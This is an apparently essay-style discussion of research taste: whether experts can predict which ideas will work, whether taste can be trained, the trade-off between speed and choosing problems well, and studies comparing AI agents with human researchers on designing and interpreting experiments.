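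Si and colleagues also read the reviewers' comments. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how good the paper would then be. One wrote that an idea was "pretty hard to predict" but would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Afterwards, nearly all of them discussed the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that they had overlooked when they saw only the ideas. A student could therefore ask a mentor to judge separately how likely an idea is to work and how much it would matter if it did.

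Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts only the first of these questions. They took 45 pairs of competing methods from published papers on language models and had 25 researchers predict which method in each pair had won on more benchmarks. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Picking the most accurate person on each topic after seeing the results raised the score to only 60%.

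The experts in this study also show that agreement can be misleading. On average, an individual sided with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, somewhat more than the 69% expected from five people flipping coins. If the experts had made their mistakes independently, that much agreement would mean that each was right about 71% of the time and the majority about 85%, but the majority was right only 49% of the time. Even allowing for the small sample, the experts must have shared many of their mistakes. One likely source, according to Wen and colleagues, is that people often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

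This test was hard because both ideas in each pair had made it into a paper. It also tested a narrow skill. A mentor who can't predict which of two good methods will score higher may still recognise a pointless project. Taste in Olah's sense also includes judging whether a problem is worth solving, which benchmark results don't measure.

### Can anyone learn to predict better?

Wen and colleagues also trained an AI system on 6,000 earlier pairs with known outcomes. It got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Before this training, the same model scored about 52%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that smaller models trained on leaderboard outcomes matched or beat the strongest general ones. So, at least in this kind of research, a learner with enough examples can find clues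 in the descriptions of ideas about which ones will work. But a person who finishes three projects a year would need 2,000 years to see 6,000 outcomes.

This fits what psychologists know about intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains reliable clues and they get enough opportunity to learn them. Experienced fire commanders can sense that a building is about to collapse because there are usually early signs and they have attended many fires. Stock pickers can't develop a similar intuition for share prices, because any public clue to a share's future is already reflected in its price.

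Research seems to lie between the two. Olah's market is far less efficient than the stock market, or nobody could hope to beat it, but researchers get much less practice than fire commanders. The conditions also vary between decisions, so a mentor who has debugged hundreds of training runs may have excellent intuition about the next experiment but do little better than guess about which field will matter in ten years. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in professional life. They cite a review that found real expertise among physicists and mathematicians but poor performance among college admissions officers and personnel selectors. Mentors make some judgements of both kinds.

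Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. A supervisor could make a milder version of this mistake by giving less time and computing power to students whose ideas seem weak, then treating the failure of those ideas as confirmation.

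Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if they have little of it. This complicates the advice to rely on a mentor's most confident judgements. Baig and colleagues found that confident researchers agreed more after discussing the proposals, but couldn't check whether those researchers were right. The mentor's record on similar decisions is a better guide, so a student could ask what similar predictions the mentor has made and how they turned out.

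### Wentworth's doubts about training

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to train people directly. *MATS Models* (Wentworth, 2022) describes workshops he ran for that summer's MATS fellows. In one exercise, a participant reads the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field, stopping after every sentence to invent a concrete example of what it might mean, while a partner complains that the example is too vague. In another, participants estimate how long each part of a program will take to run, and then run it. In the exercise closest to choosing problems, a group lists strategies for making AI safe, then works out how each would fail, how someone might repair it, and how the repair would fail. The group continues until the same obstacles keep turning up.

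People told Wentworth that they got a lot out of doing each workshop once. He says he has no idea how often they would need to repeat them, or whether the workshops have any lasting effect on people's skills. Only the running-time exercise has an easy check built in.

In an earlier post, *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, Wentworth (2021) explains why training might still be worth the trouble. If a project needs someone above average in ten unrelated skills, only one person in 1,024 will qualify, and each further skill halves that share. Training someone in ten skills takes only about ten times as long as training them in one, so for very demanding work, training should work better than selection. But Wentworth thinks that schools and companies mostly select, because systematic training requires a test of whether it is working, and anyone who has such a test can usually save effort by using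 it to pick people instead.

A mentor's rating is the obvious test of research taste, but the evidence that ratings predict results is weak. Without a better test, teachers and students can't easily tell whether an exercise has improved someone's taste or only made it more like the mentor's.

Wentworth had become more pessimistic by December 2024, when he argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field rewards people for working on easy problems. They get results and more funding, whether or not the results matter, while someone who tries a hard problem, correctly sees that they are not making progress and stops has no results to show. If he is right, many future mentors will have learned to prefer easy problems, and asking several of them for ratings won't remove the bias. He had tried training people to some extent and now saw no substitute for years of technical study. He would rather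 recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist.

Wentworth asserts more than he demonstrates here, and says he isn't trying to convince researchers who disagree with him about the state of the field. One reviewer of the post replied that much of what he criticises is sensible prioritisation of problems that people can make progress on. Hamming would probably have agreed, since Hamming didn't count a problem as important unless someone had a reasonable way to attack it. The reviewer also thought most of the post amounted to Wentworth complaining that the average alignment researcher's taste differed from his own. None of these posts is a reply to Olah, and Wentworth's doubts are more about research skill in general than about the choice of problems.

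### Do mentoring programmes improve researchers?

There seems to be no controlled study showing that mentoring programmes improve researchers' taste. AI safety fellowships commonly report how many alumni found jobs in the field, or ask participants whether the programme helped. Neither measure shows how the same people would have done without the programme. The programmes choose promising applicants, many of whom would presumably have done well anyway, so a fellowship could have an impressive record without making anyone a better researcher.

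A programme with more good applicants than places could measure its effect by choosing by lottery among those close to the cut-off, then following both the admitted and the rejected for several years. To measure the effect on taste, it would also need to ask both groups to predict the results of the same unfinished projects at the start and again at the end. Jobs and publications alone wouldn't be enough, because they also depend on technique, contacts and the prestige of having been a fellow.

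## Does working fast matter more than choosing well?

A researcher who doubts that taste can be taught might skip the exercises and run more experiments. People who recommend this claim that working fast produces more results. They also claim that it is the best way to acquire taste, because every experiment teaches the researcher something about which ideas work.

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher who mentors newcomers, gives "Getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight in what he looks for in collaborators, and driving the project's direction 20%. A collaborator who is doing really well discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked. Perez wants most experiments to take no more than about 16 hours, so that people can run one overnight, read the results in the morning and have the next one ready by evening.

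These weights give taste more importance than they appear to. They apply to highly experimental work on language models, and Perez often sets the direction himself when he works with junior collaborators. He calls project selection "also important but orthogonal" to his advice. Part of the 70% also depends on designing the smallest experiment that would test an idea and predicting which fixes will work, both of which count as taste in Nanda's wider sense.

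Nanda values speed highly when he hires, and says that researchers differ a lot in output. He attributes much of the difference to short feedback loops and noticing wasted time, and sees moving fast as partly about setting priorities. Miranda (2026) goes further, arguing that better skills and longer hours help only a little in the short run and that the large gains come from leaving things out: "Not doing something is the fastest way to make progress on everything else." Working faster in this way still depends on judging what can be left out.

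The claim about learning comes mostly from writers and programmers. Somers (2015), in *Speed matters*, argues that people who work quickly come to expect a new task to take little effort, so they start more tasks and improve with practice. "Eventually you'll be both fast and good", he writes, provided the practice is deliberate. Patrick Dubroy, in *Fast is better than slow*, recalls the best programmers he worked with and concludes that "they were great programmers because they were fast". But their speed may equally have been a result of their skill, and we can't tell from his recollections which explanation is right.

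According to the forum post *a model of research skill*, the way to "speed-run getting research taste" is to see many ideas fail or succeed. A comment on *Research is exploration* adds that taste goes out of date as a field moves on, so even experienced researchers have to keep running experiments. Both arguments leave room for learning from other people's experiments, so watching others try one's ideas, as Olah recommends, serves the same purpose.

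### More tries or better ones?

Suppose each idea has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. With n tries and a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 5% chance of success per try, ten tries give a 40% chance of at least one success. Doubling the number of tries raises that chance to 64%, and doubling the success rate raises it to 65%. When success is this rare, the two improvements help almost equally, so researchers should work on whichever is easier for them.

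For a beginner, working fast probably matters more. Perez thinks most people can become good or great by his criteria in 6 to 18 months, and says he was still bad at implementing ideas quickly about six months into his own research. Getting feedback on even one choice of problem may take longer than that. A researcher who already works fast, or who has to wait for computing time, has less to gain from working faster.

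If people also learn from each try, the balance between working fast and choosing well changes. The last column below shows the results if each try raises the success rate of the next by half a percentage point, which is an invented figure.

| Tries and starting success rate | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tries at 5% | 40% | 53% |
| 20 tries at 5% | 64% | 87% |
| 10 tries at 10% | 65% | 73% |

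If each try also improves taste, doubling the number of tries is clearly better than doubling the initial success rate. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on whether quick experiments train taste. They plausibly train tactical taste, but strategic taste much less.

The model also counts every success equally, whereas Schulman wants researchers to ask how large a success would be. Ten tries with a 5% chance of success on problems worth ten points each produce five points on average, while twenty tries at the same odds on problems worth one point each produce only one. No plausible increase in speed makes up for that difference. However, few people can tell in advance which problems are worth ten times as much.

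### Getting faster by choosing the order

Some speed comes from good judgement. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) considers projects in which several uncertain steps must all succeed. He used to do the easy steps first, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard one and have to throw away most of the work. He now recommends starting with the steps that are most informative per unit of time, usually those with the highest chance of failure per hour of work.

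Suppose a project needs step A, which takes four weeks and succeeds 90% of the time, and step B, which takes one week and succeeds 30% of the time. The researcher abandons the project if either step fails.

- Starting with A takes 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 weeks on average.
- Starting with B takes 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 weeks on average.

The project has a 27% chance of success whether the researcher starts with A or B. But in a year of similar projects, a researcher who starts with B gets through about 24 attempts instead of about 11, without writing code any faster.

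The general rule is to divide each step's chance of failure by its length and start with the step that scores highest. Here A scores 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 per week and B scores 0.7. This assumes that a failure only becomes apparent at the end of a step. For failures that could become apparent at any moment, Steinhardt uses −ln(p) / t, where p is the chance of success and t is the time, which gives 0.026 for A and 1.2 for B. The two formulas can rank steps differently when their scores are close. Steinhardt concedes that people can't estimate the probabilities well, and he sorts his own estimates into rough groups.

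Steinhardt saves more time by looking for a quick test of each step before doing any of them properly. Suppose a one-day trial of step B would stop half of all projects, all of them ones where B would have failed. The average time then drops from 2.2 weeks to 1.9, including the day spent on the trial. Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average. He says that other changes helped too, so we can't tell from his record how much the ordering contributed.

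Wentworth tried to teach his MATS fellows something similar in 2022. *MATS Models* describes an exercise called Fast Experiment Design, in which participants take a concept or an argument and invent quick ways to probe it. He tells them to look for a way of viewing the system that would answer their question and might also reveal things they hadn't thought to ask. He advises against aiming at a yes-or-no question because the answer can provide at most one bit of information.

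Wentworth's example uses the singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. A researcher might want to know whether part of a neural network squeezes everything through a single direction. If one singular value is far larger than the rest, the answer is probably yes. Computing the full list takes no longer than checking for this, and it could also show that five directions matter or that there is no clear cut-off. Wentworth considers a faster feedback loop "proportionately more useful", so an experiment that reveals twice as much in the same time should be as good as one that takes half as long. He admits that the exercise depended heavily on his feedback about whether an idea really involved looking at the system. Without him, participants would have had trouble telling whether they were doing it well.

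### The case against haste

In a reply that Olah included in his note, Andy Matuschak describes a mistake that fast workers are especially prone to: "running to make an idea happen as soon as it seems tractable". Having a workable approach is exciting, but when Matuschak lets an idea sit for longer, he can often develop a deeper version and pursue that instead. The great scientists Hamming described did drop everything when they saw an approach, but they had already been thinking about their problems for years.

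Schulman believes that switching problems too often is a more common mistake than switching too rarely. In machine learning, an idea that could work may show no promising results because of one wrong detail, while other ideas will fail however long anyone works on them. Early results look the same in both cases. Another promising idea then comes along, and it usually disappoints at first too. Looking back over several months, Schulman expects to see many small dead ends, but he wants most of the time to have gone into projects that produced something finished, such as a paper or a blog post. For people tempted by new ideas, he suggests setting aside a fixed amount of time for them, perhaps one day a week, though he hasn't tried this himself.

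His warning exposes a weakness in the calculations above, which assume that a quick try is as good as a slow one. Suppose researchers make twenty tries instead of ten by giving up early, but miss half of the ideas that would have worked. Each try then has a 2.5% chance of success instead of 5%, so their chance of at least one success is still about 40%. They may also learn the wrong lesson from each good idea they abandoned. Steinhardt is interested in failing quickly, but he thinks one failed experiment usually rules out only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an approach. He therefore asks why the experiment failed, and wants a solid argument before he gives up on the whole approach.

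Olah warns about the opposite mistake, becoming too attached to a direction, and Nanda tells beginners to abandon short projects by default. This advice conflicts with Schulman's less than it seems to, because Nanda's beginners are practising and lose little by dropping a good project, while Schulman is describing people who hope to solve a hard problem.

Counting output can also change which problems people choose. Jason Wei recalls in *Practicing AI research* that he first aimed to get as many conference papers accepted as possible, and he blames that goal for some of his incremental work in 2021. Problems whose value takes years to become clear score badly on any weekly measure. But Peter Bailis argues in *Lean Research* that people who complain about a lack of long-term research often confuse "short-term research taste with short-term execution". A researcher can work towards a distant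 goal through quick tests, as Schulman did with his running humanoid. These tests can show whether the work is progressing, but the researcher still has to decide, with little evidence, whether the goal is worth several years.

### When AI agents run the experiments

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that carrying out research with AI agents now takes almost no human time, although it still takes computing power. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

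They also make a strong argument for speed over taste. Breakthrough ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a lab that can run many more experiments will advance quickly even with ordinary judgement. But they also report that Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. When everybody can write experiments quickly but computing power limits how many they can run, researchers can only improve the share of experiments that succeed.

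Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this kind of judgement in *TasteVal*. They define research taste broadly, including the choice of problems, but test only how well a person or model designs experiments and interprets the results once the problem is fixed. In each of eight AI research tasks, the participant describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, runs them and reports back. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single powerful chip. By their definition, a researcher who reaches a given score with half an expert's computing time has twice the expert's taste.

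Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the models have recently improved mainly by reaching good results sooner.

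The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied across repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Jaffe and Sherburn found no essential component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the human ones.

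In a further test, they made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, much as Nanda advises people to do. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. The extra thinking might also have helped even without the predictions.

These tasks suit quick experimenters because they usually give a reliable score within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Models also lag behind people when there is no score to aim for, as in the proposal comparisons by Baig and colleagues.

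Anthropic compared models with its own researchers on real work. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models only what had happened before the detour, and asked each what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates are accurate, a model would do better than researchers on more than half of all decisions only if the researchers were taking a detour in over two thirds of them. The judge may also favour suggestions from models like itself.

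All these comparisons begin after someone has chosen the problem. In another Anthropic project, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. More runs on the small models could have raised the score further without revealing this limitation.
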